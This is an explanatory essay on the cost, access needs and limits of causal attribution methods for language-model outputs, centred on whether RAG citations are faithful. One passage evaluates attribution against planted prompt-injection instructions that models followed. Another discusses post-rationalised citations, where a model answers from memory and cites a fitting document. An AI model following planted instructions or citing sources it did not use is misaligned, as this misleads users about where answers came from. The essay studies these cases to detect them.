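# Cost, access requirements and coverage limits of causal attribution methods for large language models

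## What would a causal explanation of a citation be?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Causal attribution methods are used to find what made such a model produce a particular output. Some remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Others alter values inside the network while it runs, or use derivatives to estimate the effect of altering them.

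Citations make a good test case for these methods. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents that match a user's question, and the model answers with those documents in its prompt. Many RAG systems also instruct the model to cite the documents as it writes. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the answer came from the cited document, though readers naturally assume it did. The answer may already have been in the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training.

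In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, comes to attach a citation. One of their prompts contains a single document, which reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and a question about the capital of Uganda. The model's instructions are to use and cite the document if it is relevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if it is not, never to cite information from elsewhere, and to put the citation right after the information it belongs to. The prompt also supplies the opening words of the reply, so the model only has to name the city and then either open a bracket for the citation or end the sentence.

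Suppose the model writes "Kampala" and cites the document. One can then ask:

- Does the document support the answer?
- Did the document influence the answer?
- If there were several documents, which of them had the influence?
- Which parts of the network produced the citation marker?

Anyone can check whether the document supports the answer by comparing the two sentences. Its influence is harder to establish, because a model of this size has very probably learned the capital of Uganda in training. Whether the model obeyed the rule against citing information from elsewhere depends on whether the answer came from the document or from training. This prompt contains only one document, but a working RAG system may supply five, two of which contain the same fact, so we would also need to determine which one the model used. The question about internal parts concerns the citation marker, which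 can have different causes from the word "Kampala". A document could have no effect on the choice of city and still cause the model to add the marker.

### What the model computes

Models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Van Dort and Heuss measure the tendency to cite as the logit of the opening bracket minus the logit of the full stop. A difference of 2 makes the bracket about 7.4 times as likely as the full stop. The measure captures whether a citation begins, but not which document number comes next.

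For a whole response, the probabilities of the tokens multiply, so their logarithms add up. In the notation of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, with a context C, a query Q and a response R made of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on:

log p(R | C, Q) = log p(r₁ | C, Q) + log p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) + …

A response of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. Many attribution methods hold the response fixed, change the context and recompute the log-probability. They therefore need response scoring, which computes the probability of a text the user supplies. A service that returns only newly generated answers does not provide it.

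Llama and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the vector at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these reads the stream and adds its own output to it. After ℓ layers the stream holds the original token vector plus everything that the components have written so far:

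h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of attention output and MLP output

At the top layer, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix to get one logit per vocabulary token (*VISIT*, 2023). The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

For each position, an attention head computes a set of weights over positions in the text and copies in a mixture of information according to those weights. An MLP applies the same transformation at every position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything in the Kampala document that affects the bracket must have passed through attention heads at some point. MLPs mostly transform information that is already at a position, and Barez and colleagues also connect them with the recall of facts learned in training. Information from the document passes through MLPs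 as well, so it would be an oversimplification to say that heads handle the document and MLPs handle memory.

Because the stream is a sum, one can isolate a single head's contribution to it. But later components take earlier outputs as input, so switching off one head also changes the outputs of components above it. The head's total effect on the bracket logit includes the effects of those changes as well as its direct contribution.

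Finally, the backward pass starts from one chosen output number, such as the difference between the bracket and full-stop logits, and works back through the network to compute how fast that number would change if each activation or input changed slightly. A single pass gives all of these rates of change, which are called gradients.

### Support and influence

Researchers have used "attribution" to mean both support and influence. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gave the two separate names. A corroborative attribution links output to a source that supports it, whether word for word, in paraphrase or by implication. A contributive attribution links output to a source that helped to cause it, judged by comparison with what the model would have produced without that source.

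Worledge and colleagues confined contributive attribution to training data, where the comparison requires a model trained without the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the prompt and called it context attribution. This comparison is far easier to make, because one can delete the document from the prompt and run the same model again. If "Kampala" came from the model's weights, its contributive sources in the original sense are somewhere in the training data, while a context attribution method should not attribute the word to any part of the prompt.

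A corroborative attribution does not depend on the model. The document would support "Kampala" just as well if another model or a person had written it. An outside program can therefore check support without access to the model, usually with a classifier for natural language inference, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Such a check cannot establish that the document influenced the answer, because the result is the same however the answer was produced. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) also point out in *Cited but Unused* that a model answering from memory tends to pick a citation that agrees with what it has written, so the unfaithful citations will pass a support check.

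The corresponding terms for citations come from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. It is faithful if three conditions hold:

1. The document is among those retrieved.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document had a causal impact on the claim.

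Correctness is thus necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Their example is a question about the capital of Germany, with one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's night-life. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from memory and then attaches the first document because it fits, the citation is post-rationalised, although the output is identical. If it attaches the night-life document because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is both post-rationalised and wrong. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), which reproduces the experiments of Wallat and colleagues, distinguishes whether the passage supports the sentence from whether the model used the passage.

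A passage can also influence an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, while a contributive method would identify the misread passage, which a person correcting the answer needs. Citing that passage would still not be faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because the passage does not support the claim.

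Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for documents to attach. Wallat and colleagues class those citations as unfaithful by design. Whether a citation is faithful is an open question only when the model writes it along with the answer, as in the Kampala prompt.

The phrase "causal impact" remains hard to define. Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract, and they propose more concrete requirements. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the answer or the process behind it. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. In the Kampala example, the altered document might read "Gulu is the capital of Uganda". A model that now answers "Gulu" has followed the document, while one that still answers "Kampala" has relied on memory. Abbas and colleagues base their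 measurements on such substitutions.

Such a test shows what the model does when the document conflicts with its memory, but in the original prompt the two agree, and either might have been enough to produce the answer. If the document is deleted, the model may well still answer "Kampala", even if it relied on the document the first time. Probabilities can reveal an effect that the wording hides, for instance if the probability of "Kampala" drops from 0.99 to 0.90. Whether a drop of that size counts as influence is partly a matter of definition. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the model's loss, which is a change in probability, from a change in the output's meaning. For an answer that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, they count a shift to "at least 3,000 kilometers" as a change in meaning, but not a shift to the same length in metres, although either could come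 with a large change in probability.

If deleting or editing a document changes the answer, the document had an effect. Van Dort and Heuss's conclusion that faithfulness is not observable from inputs and outputs alone is therefore too strong as a general claim. It does hold where the document and the model's memory agree, since both would lead to the same text. Even there, intervening inside the model may not settle the question. Many behaviours run along several redundant pathways, as Barez and colleagues note, so blocking a pathway that was in use can leave the output unchanged.

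### Ablation, gradients and probes

Ablation methods remove something and measure how the output changes. In the prompt, they remove a source, which can be a document, a sentence or even a word. The simplest version, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use as a baseline, gives each source a leave-one-out score, the fall in the response's log-probability when only that source is removed. If the probability drops from 0.36 to 0.09, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. Inside the model, experimenters usually replace an activation instead of deleting it. Van Dort and Heuss use a procedure called activation patching. They run each prompt twice, once with the relevant document and once with an unrelated sentence of matching structure in its place, then copy activations from one run into the other and measure how far the preference for the bracket moves. The evidence is causal because the experimenter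 makes the change, but testing each source or component takes at least one more run. Scores can also depend on whether a document is removed or replaced with an irrelevant one.

Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs by using one forward and one backward pass to calculate how sensitive the output is to each input token and activation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues include a baseline of this type, which scores a source by the size of the gradient of the response's log-probability. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects that activation patching would measure for internal components. Because gradients describe the effect of very small changes, they may poorly predict the effect of removing a whole document. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's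 parameters, which casts doubt on whether they explain the model.

Probing changes nothing in the model. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from activations. One could collect activations at the last position from a few hundred prompts like the Kampala one, half of them with an irrelevant document, and train a probe to tell the halves apart. If the probe were right 95 per cent of the time, the activations would contain information about the document's relevance, but the components that raise the bracket logit might not use that information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes between the availability of information and its causal use, and mentions that probes have recovered the correct answer from models that were writing a wrong one.

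A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), observes that researchers often take low accuracy to mean that the property is absent from the representation. Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probes. They recommend using probes to find candidates, which an intervention such as patching can then test.

### The complaint about earlier methods

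Van Dort and Heuss chose activation patching because they were dissatisfied with earlier work on the causes of RAG answers. They name four approaches: gradient-based saliency, hidden-state analysis, context perturbation as used by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, and a method based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They grant that all four have a better claim to faithfulness than support checks do, but object that the methods often need a lot of computation, require full access to the model, and rely on removing whole sentences, which is too coarse to catch finer influences. They add that nobody had used such methods to map a citation decision from beginning to end.

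The methods covered by the complaint have rather different needs. Context attribution by ablation requires the probability of a supplied response under altered prompts, but no activations or gradients. Its coarseness is a choice, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues work mainly with sentences but define a source so that it can be as small as a word. Gradient methods require the model's weights but can work with very few passes. Activation patching needs full access and a great many runs, so the objections about computation and access still apply to van Dort and Heuss's work. They make progress on the missing map of components, but acknowledge that it is incomplete: they studied one model, located the components mainly using prompts with a single document, and did not trace the directed connections between those components.

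Each method therefore needs to be tested for cost, access, coarseness and coverage separately. We start with the most direct experiment, removing a passage from the prompt and scoring the answer again.

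## What does it cost to find the passages an answer depended on?

Scoring an answer takes much less time than writing one. A model that writes has to finish each token before it can start on the next. When the user supplies the whole answer, one forward pass gives its log-probability. The leave-one-out score of a source sᵢ is the difference between two of these:

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

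One pass over the full prompt gives the left-hand term for every source. The right-hand term needs a separate pass for each source, because the original run does not show what the network would have computed without that source. A context of d sources therefore takes d + 1 passes.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, convert passes into arithmetic with a common approximation:

operations per pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

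For a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 3,000 tokens, this comes to 48 trillion operations, which would take about a quarter of a second on hardware that sustained 200 trillion operations a second. If the prompt has 98 sentences, leave-one-out takes 99 passes, nearly all of them over almost the full text. That is about 4,700 trillion operations, or 24 seconds if the passes run one after another. The rule leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length, so its estimates are somewhat low for long prompts.

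Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the remaining sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. A leave-one-out score for the middle sentence would therefore reflect both the loss of its content and the changed meaning of the sentence after it. Every method that deletes text has this problem.

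### Removing many passages at once

Leave-one-out spends a whole pass to learn about one source. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets information about all the sources from every pass. It works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each source to decide whether it stays in the prompt. Record the outcome as a list of ones and zeros, and repeat until there are, say, 32 lists.
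2. For each list, delete the sources marked zero and compute the probability p of the original response.
3. Convert each probability into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear equation that predicts the log odds from the ones and zeros.
5. Take the weight of each source in the equation as its score.

Step 3 converts probabilities because they must lie between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value. A probability of 0.95 becomes 2.94, and 0.10 becomes −2.20. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the result a logit-scaled probability, which is different from the logit of a token.

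With v₁ to v_d for the ones and zeros, the equation is

predicted log odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

With 98 weights to find and only 32 measurements, infinitely many sets of weights fit the measurements perfectly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues choose among them with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which makes sense only if few sources matter. They checked this assumption on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles, counting a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. The number of relevant sources was often small, even when the context was long.

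In ContextCite's worked example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out needs 98 passes over shortened prompts, plus one over the original. Testing every combination of sentences would take 2⁹⁸ passes, about 3 × 10²⁹. ContextCite used 32 passes. Each sentence is missing from about half of them, so the average result with the sentence can be compared with the average without it. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect. The measured log odds fell into four clusters, according to which of the two were present, and removing both had roughly the sum of their separate effects, a pattern that a linear equation can represent. In theory, the number of passes needed depends much more on how many sources matter than on how many there are.

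### How well it works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring sources, with k set to 1, 3 or 5. A larger drop means the method has found more influential sources. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the scores predict the response's probability when random sets of sources are removed. It is the rank correlation, across removals, between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the actual probabilities.

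They ran both tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, which has questions about a single Wikipedia article; Hotpot QA, whose questions require facts from several documents; and CNN DailyMail, a collection of news articles to summarise. The models were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and a measure of semantic similarity, and it improved with 64, 128 or 256. A smaller trial on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

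Each test favours one of the methods. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out by definition selects the source whose removal causes the largest drop. The linear datamodeling score favours ContextCite because it uses random removals drawn in the same way as those ContextCite learns from. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one source from the full context, so there is no reason to expect it to predict the effect of removing half the sentences.

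Attribution can be tested on attacks in which someone plants an instruction in a document and the model follows it, because the cause is known in advance. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first 90 times. In a set of twenty handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 per cent of cases. One of the failures involved an instruction to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. The model added the false detail but otherwise answered much as it would have without the instruction, so the planted sentence had little effect on the probability of the whole response. A planted command that takes over the response is about the easiest cause to find, and there is less evidence that the method finds subtler influences.

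The saving over leave-one-out depends on the length of the context. CNN DailyMail articles average 32 sentences, so 32 random removals take about as many passes as leave-one-out. TyDi QA articles average 166 sentences and run up to 872, so 32 removals usually take far fewer passes. Using smaller sources also takes more compute. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated single words as sources, ContextCite remained competitive with the other methods but predicted the effects of random removals less accurately. They suggest that this may be because a statement can depend on many words at once, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

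### What "32 times the cost" means

Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that attribution with 32 removals takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response. They count generation as one pass and each removal as another. The ratio of arithmetic operations is lower, because a random removal deletes half of the context on average. If the 8-billion-parameter model writes 100 tokens from the 3,000-token prompt, generation takes about 50 trillion operations by the rule above. A scoring run over half the context takes about 26 trillion, so 32 runs take about 820 trillion, or between 16 and 17 times as many as generation.

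The model has to generate the 100 tokens of the response one after another, but the 32 scoring runs are independent and can all run at once on enough hardware. This shortens the wait without reducing the computation, so an operator who wants attributions for every answer still has to do all 32 runs each time. If attributions are needed only for disputed answers, the operator can wait until someone asks, because the method works on any existing response.

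Once the runs are complete, attributing further statements in the same response takes almost no extra computation, because each run has already produced a probability for every token of the response, given the tokens before it. To attribute the third sentence alone, one adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens in each run and fits the equation again. The same runs could be used to attribute a citation marker. In the Kampala prompt, scoring the opening bracket separately from the city's name would show whether the document affects the bracket, the name or both.

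These separate scores hold the earlier text of the response fixed, which can hide a document's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the year, which is already in the response, so removing the document that supplied the year barely changes the probability of the second sentence. ContextCite would then give that sentence no source. The same can happen with a citation marker that follows an answer, because the marker may follow from the answer even if the answer depends entirely on a document.

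### Two passages with the same fact

Search results often repeat each other. Suppose passages A and B state the same fact, and the model gives the correct answer with a probability of 0.95 if it sees either or both, and 0.10 if it sees neither. Removing either passage alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, although the answer depends almost entirely on having at least one of them.

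Random removals avoid this result because some of them delete both passages. The table gives the four possible prompts, with the predictions of an ordinary linear fit with no penalty. The fit uses probabilities instead of log odds to keep the numbers readable.

| Passages in the prompt | Actual probability | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.3125 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.7375 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0.7375 |
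| A and B | 0.95 | 1.1625 |

The weight of A is the average probability with A minus the average without it: 0.95 − 0.525 = 0.425. B has the same weight. Every prediction is off by 0.2125, and one exceeds 1, but the weights still show that both passages matter.

Shapley values give the same answer by a different calculation. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To calculate them here, one adds the passages to an empty prompt in every possible order and averages what each passage contributes when it is added. A contributes 0.85 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after B, so its value is 0.425. The values always add up to the difference between the results with the full context and with an empty one, which is 0.85 in this case.

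The Shapley value and the linear weight no longer agree when there are more copies. With m passages that state the same fact, each Shapley value is 0.85/m. The linear weight is 0.85/2^(m−1), because a passage makes a difference only in runs where all the other copies are missing. For five copies, the Shapley value is 0.17 and the linear weight is about 0.05. On average, only one random removal in 32 deletes all five copies, so an experiment with 32 removals has a 36 per cent chance of containing no run in which the answer fails.

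Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear equation becomes inaccurate when many sources repeat the same information. They recommend holding out a few runs to test the equation's predictions, but those runs may also miss the rare case in which every copy is removed. A single pass with no context would show the copies' combined effect but could not divide it among them.

Exact Shapley values require a pass for each of the 2^d combinations of d sources, so in practice people estimate them. Kernel SHAP (2017) does this with a regression that gives the most weight to passes with nearly all or nearly none of the sources present. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with their own method, ContextCite, which weights passes equally, and found that ContextCite picked out more influential sources, especially when there were few passes. Shapley values have better theoretical guarantees, but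 with 32 passes the Kernel SHAP estimate was worse.

### Cheaper leave-one-out

In 2024, leave-one-out had a reputation as sound but impractical. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the computation it needs by combining several shortcuts, which they called AttriBoT.

One shortcut is to reuse computation. In a model like Llama, each position draws only on the text before it, so removing sentence 60 doesn't change the keys and values that each layer computes for the first 59 sentences. The program can store these instead of computing them again. Averaged over all sentences, this saves half of the arithmetic. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times, and the scores changed only by rounding errors. ContextCite would gain very little from this, because a random removal usually deletes something near the start of the context.

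Another shortcut is to search in stages. Liu and colleagues remove each paragraph in turn, keep the few whose removal does the most harm, and then remove single sentences from a prompt containing only those paragraphs. If the 98 sentences formed 14 paragraphs of seven, and two paragraphs were kept, the search would take 14 passes over long prompts and 14 over very short ones, about a sixth of the arithmetic of full leave-one-out. The procedure assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The two had a correlation of 0.97 on Hotpot QA with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

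Having a small model of the same family score the large model's response after each removal saves the most computation. On Hotpot QA, leave-one-out scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion model, and scores from a 1-billion model still reached 0.88. These correlations are good for finding a relevant sentence, but they don't establish what influenced the large model's response. The small model may need a document for a fact that the large model can produce without it, and its scores would then show an influence that the document did not have. One remedy is to use the small model to discard most of the context and the large model to score what remains. When the 8-billion model kept its ten highest-scoring sources, they included 85 per cent of the ones that stood out in the large model's own scores.

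Liu and colleagues report that combining the shortcuts sped up attribution by more than 300 times, making it 30 times faster than generating the response. These figures imply that exact leave-one-out takes about ten times as long as generation, much less than the number of passes would suggest. AttriBoT also matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation. Accuracy here means how well a method ranks at the top the sources whose exact leave-one-out scores stand out from the rest. ContextCite isn't designed to reproduce those scores, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

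A method that agrees with leave-one-out also reproduces its errors. If two paragraphs state the same fact, each gets a score near zero, and the staged search may discard both before scoring any sentences. If both copies are in one paragraph, that paragraph survives, but its sentences then score zero. A 1-billion-parameter substitute gives a 70-fold speed-up for the 70-billion-parameter model, but only an 8-fold speed-up for an 8-billion-parameter model such as the one in van Dort and Heuss's study.

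### Tracing single words with gradients

MIRAGE (Qi and colleagues, 2024) first identifies the words of an answer that depend on the context, then traces them to their origin. According to *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses MIRAGE as a baseline, the method compares the model's predictions for each token of the answer with and without the retrieved text. It selects the tokens whose predictions shift strongly and, for each one, computes the gradient of the model's preference for that token over an alternative, with respect to the prompt tokens. Adding up the gradients within a sentence or document gives a score for that sentence or document.

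Selecting the tokens takes only two forward passes, and because this step removes all the documents together, it can detect an effect that two redundant documents share. Tracing takes more computation because each selected token needs its own backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, or 96 trillion operations in the running example. An answer with ten selected tokens would need about 1,000 trillion operations in all, as much as 21 forward passes. A backward pass also requires keeping the activations of the forward run in memory, which a scoring pass does not. The gradients still describe only the effects of small changes, and when either of two documents is enough to make a token nearly certain, a small change to one of them may have almost no effect.

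Li and colleagues estimate that MIRAGE needs about four times as much computation as their own method on long contexts. In their formula, the number of gradient computations depends on the number of sentences in the context. If it depends instead on the number of selected tokens, MIRAGE needs much less computation than the formula implies when the answer is short and the context is long.

### Comparing whole distributions

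The method of Li and colleagues is called ARC-JSD, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It removes one sentence at a time, just as leave-one-out does, but measures the effect differently. At each position of the response, ARC-JSD computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's distributions over the vocabulary with and without the sentence, then adds up the results. For distributions P and P′ with average M, the divergence is

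JSD(P, P′) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M)

where KL(P ‖ M) is the average, under P, of log(P/M). The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2 if they have nothing in common. Unlike the leave-one-out score, it registers probability that moves between words the response does not contain, so it requires the full distribution at every position.

Li and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on TyDi QA, Hotpot QA and MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts. They report that ARC-JSD found the correct sentence more often than ContextCite, MIRAGE and one other baseline, with an average improvement of about 10.7 per cent, and that it ran up to three times as fast as ContextCite with 256 removals. ARC-JSD also did better in further tests on an 80-billion-parameter model and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that van Dort and Heuss studied.

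In these tests, the correct sentence is the one that the dataset's creators marked as containing the answer, so methods are scored on finding sentences that support the answer. If a model answered from memory, no sentence would have influenced its answer, but a method that picked the marked sentence would still get full credit. ARC-JSD's higher accuracy is useful to someone looking for evidence, but it does not establish that ARC-JSD is better than ContextCite at finding causes.

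ARC-JSD also takes as many passes as leave-one-out, one per sentence plus one. It needs less compute than ContextCite with 256 removals, but the published comparison exaggerates the difference because it squares ContextCite's number of runs and leaves out the length of the context. On MuSiQue, where contexts average 94 sentences, the published formula gives ContextCite with 256 removals more than seven times the compute of ARC-JSD. Applying the usual rule to ContextCite's half-length prompts gives 1.4 times. With 32 removals, ContextCite needs about a sixth of the compute of ARC-JSD, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it needs less on contexts of more than 32 sentences.

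The next table applies the rule to the 8-billion-parameter model and the prompt of 98 sentences and 3,000 tokens. It leaves out the question and the response, which are short.

| Method | Passes | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out or ARC-JSD | 99 forward | 4,700 |
| Leave-one-out with stored computation | 99 forward, most of them partial | 2,400 |
| Leave-one-out in stages (two of 14 paragraphs kept) | about 30 forward, half of them short | 770 |
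| Leave-one-out on a 1-billion-parameter substitute | 99 forward | 590 |
| ContextCite, 32 removals | 32 forward, half-length | 770 |
| ContextCite, 256 removals | 256 forward, half-length | 6,100 |
| MIRAGE, ten selected tokens | 2 forward, 10 backward | 1,000 |

ARC-JSD also misses repeated facts because it removes one sentence at a time. One published example asks for the birth date of a member of the Swedish band Ratata. The sentence with Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64. To pick the right person, the model also needed to know that Scocco was connected with the band, but the two sentences that say so scored 0.11 and 0.03. They may have scored low because when either one was removed, the other still supplied the connection.

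This affects Li and colleagues' proposal to flag an answer as having little evidence if no sentence scores above 0.02 bits. They reason that the model either answered from memory or was given irrelevant documents. But two documents that both name Kampala as the capital of Uganda could produce the same low scores even if the model relied on them. One more pass, with both documents removed, would distinguish these cases.

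### From passages to components

Li and colleagues also use the divergence to rank the model's attention heads and MLP layers. They run the model on the full context and again without the highest-scoring sentence, and record the output of every head and MLP layer. They then convert each output into a distribution over the vocabulary with the logit lens, which applies the normalisation and the matrix that the model normally uses only at its top layer. The components whose distributions differ most between the two runs rank highest. In most of the tests, the top-ranked attention heads were in the higher layers and the top-ranked MLPs were in the middle and higher layers.

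Ranking every component takes only two runs, but the ranking alone is not causal evidence, because a component's output may change with its input without affecting the answer. Li and colleagues therefore intervened on the components they had found. Disabling the ten highest-ranked heads shifted the response by an average divergence of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. This result is weak because the spread given for the random heads, 0.76, is wide enough to include 2.23.

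A second intervention gave clearer results. It weakened the five highest-ranked components whenever they seemed to push the model away from its answer. On 200 HotpotQA questions, this reduced the share of answers that contradicted a fact in the context from 13.4 to 8.2 per cent, a difference of about ten answers, while factual accuracy stayed about the same. Weakening random components reduced the share only to 12.7 per cent and lowered accuracy.

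In the most direct check, Li and colleagues disabled each head and each MLP layer in turn and measured how much worse ARC-JSD became at finding the marked sentence. They used TyDi QA and the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B. Disabling components with higher divergence worsened ARC-JSD more. The model has 28 layers with 12 heads each, or 364 components including the MLPs. If they used all 440 questions, whose contexts average only about five sentences, the check took more than 900,000 forward passes.

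## What does it cost to find the parts of the model responsible?

Li and colleagues moved from removing parts of the prompt to removing parts of the model when they disabled heads and MLPs one at a time. The result of disabling a component depends on what replaces its activation. Zero is the simplest replacement, but a component may never output zero in normal use, in which case the layers above it receive an input that would not otherwise occur. Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the same model on a similar prompt.

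In the Kampala example, the clean prompt contains the document about Uganda, and the corrupted prompt has an unrelated sentence in its place. The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns one of them once for each component. In each rerun, the experimenter replaces that component's output with its output from the other prompt's run, lets the later layers recompute, and measures how much the preference for the bracket changes.

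The document matters more on some prompts than on others, so raw movements are hard to compare. Experimenters therefore often divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With LD for the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop, the normalised score is

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If restoring one head's clean output raises LD in the corrupted run from −2 to 1, the head scores 3/6, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch left LD unchanged, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. Scores can fall outside this range, and they become unstable when the gap is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise.

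### Restoring and corrupting

Patching works in two directions, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call denoising and noising. Denoising puts one clean activation into the corrupted run. It tests whether that component is sufficient to bring the citation back while everything else stays corrupted. Noising puts one corrupted activation into the clean run, and tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can disagree completely, as in the case of two heads that both affect the bracket:

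| How the heads work | Share of the gap recovered by restoring one head | Share of the gap lost by corrupting one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 | 0 |
| Both heads must act | 0 | 1 |

The two heads in the first row are redundant, like two passages that state the same fact. Only corrupting activations will miss both heads, because when one is corrupted the other still produces the output, and only restoring activations will miss the pair in the second row. Using both tests doubles the number of runs.

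Neither direction identifies a component that behaves identically on both prompts. For example, a head might detect that the city's name is complete and signal that a bracket or full stop should follow. It would do so whichever document is present, so it would score 0 even if the model needed it to open a bracket.

### Counting the runs

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 1,056 components. Patching each component once, in one direction, on 100 prompt pairs takes 105,600 forward passes. If the prompts have 150 tokens, each pass takes 2.4 trillion operations by the usual rule, and the experiment takes about 21 minutes on hardware that sustains 200 trillion operations a second. With RAG prompts of 3,000 tokens, it takes seven hours. Starting each pass at the patched layer roughly halves the time, because nothing below that layer changes.

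These figures assume that each patch replaces a component's output at every position in the text. To learn where in the prompt a head has its effect, the experimenter has to patch each position separately. This raises the count to 15.8 million passes (a little over two days) for prompts of 150 tokens and 317 million passes (2.4 years) for prompts of 3,000 tokens.

Testing smaller components takes even more compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLPs, or 458,752 at every token position. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, processes a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Exact patching would need a separate forward pass for each activation.

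### Tracing connections

Path patching tests whether one head feeds another, which can't be determined from their scores alone, even if both are high. A head in layer 10 might detect that the document is relevant and pass this on to a head in layer 20 that raises the bracket logit, or the two might act independently. To test the connection, the experimenter changes the output of the lower head (the sender), keeps all other heads in between at their original outputs, and records the new output of the upper head (the receiver). The experimenter then inserts that new output into an otherwise normal run and measures the bracket preference. The experimenter also chooses whether the MLPs in between may respond to the change, which determines whether a route through an MLP counts as part of the connection.

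Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so connections only run between heads in different layers. The 32 layers form 496 pairs, each with 1,024 possible connections between heads, for a total of 507,904. Testing all of them on 100 prompt pairs takes 50.8 million passes, or about a week for the short prompts and 141 days for the long ones. Testing connections to and from MLPs would require additional passes.

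Searching backwards from the output takes much less computation. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* to study how models keep track of objects in boxes. They first looked for heads that directly raise the probability of the right object, then for heads that feed those, and continued until they had four groups. On a model with 1,024 heads, four such sweeps take at most 4,096 passes per prompt pair, less than 1 per cent of the number needed to test every pair of heads. As with staged leave-one-out, if an important head narrowly misses selection in one sweep, the search also misses the heads that act only through it.

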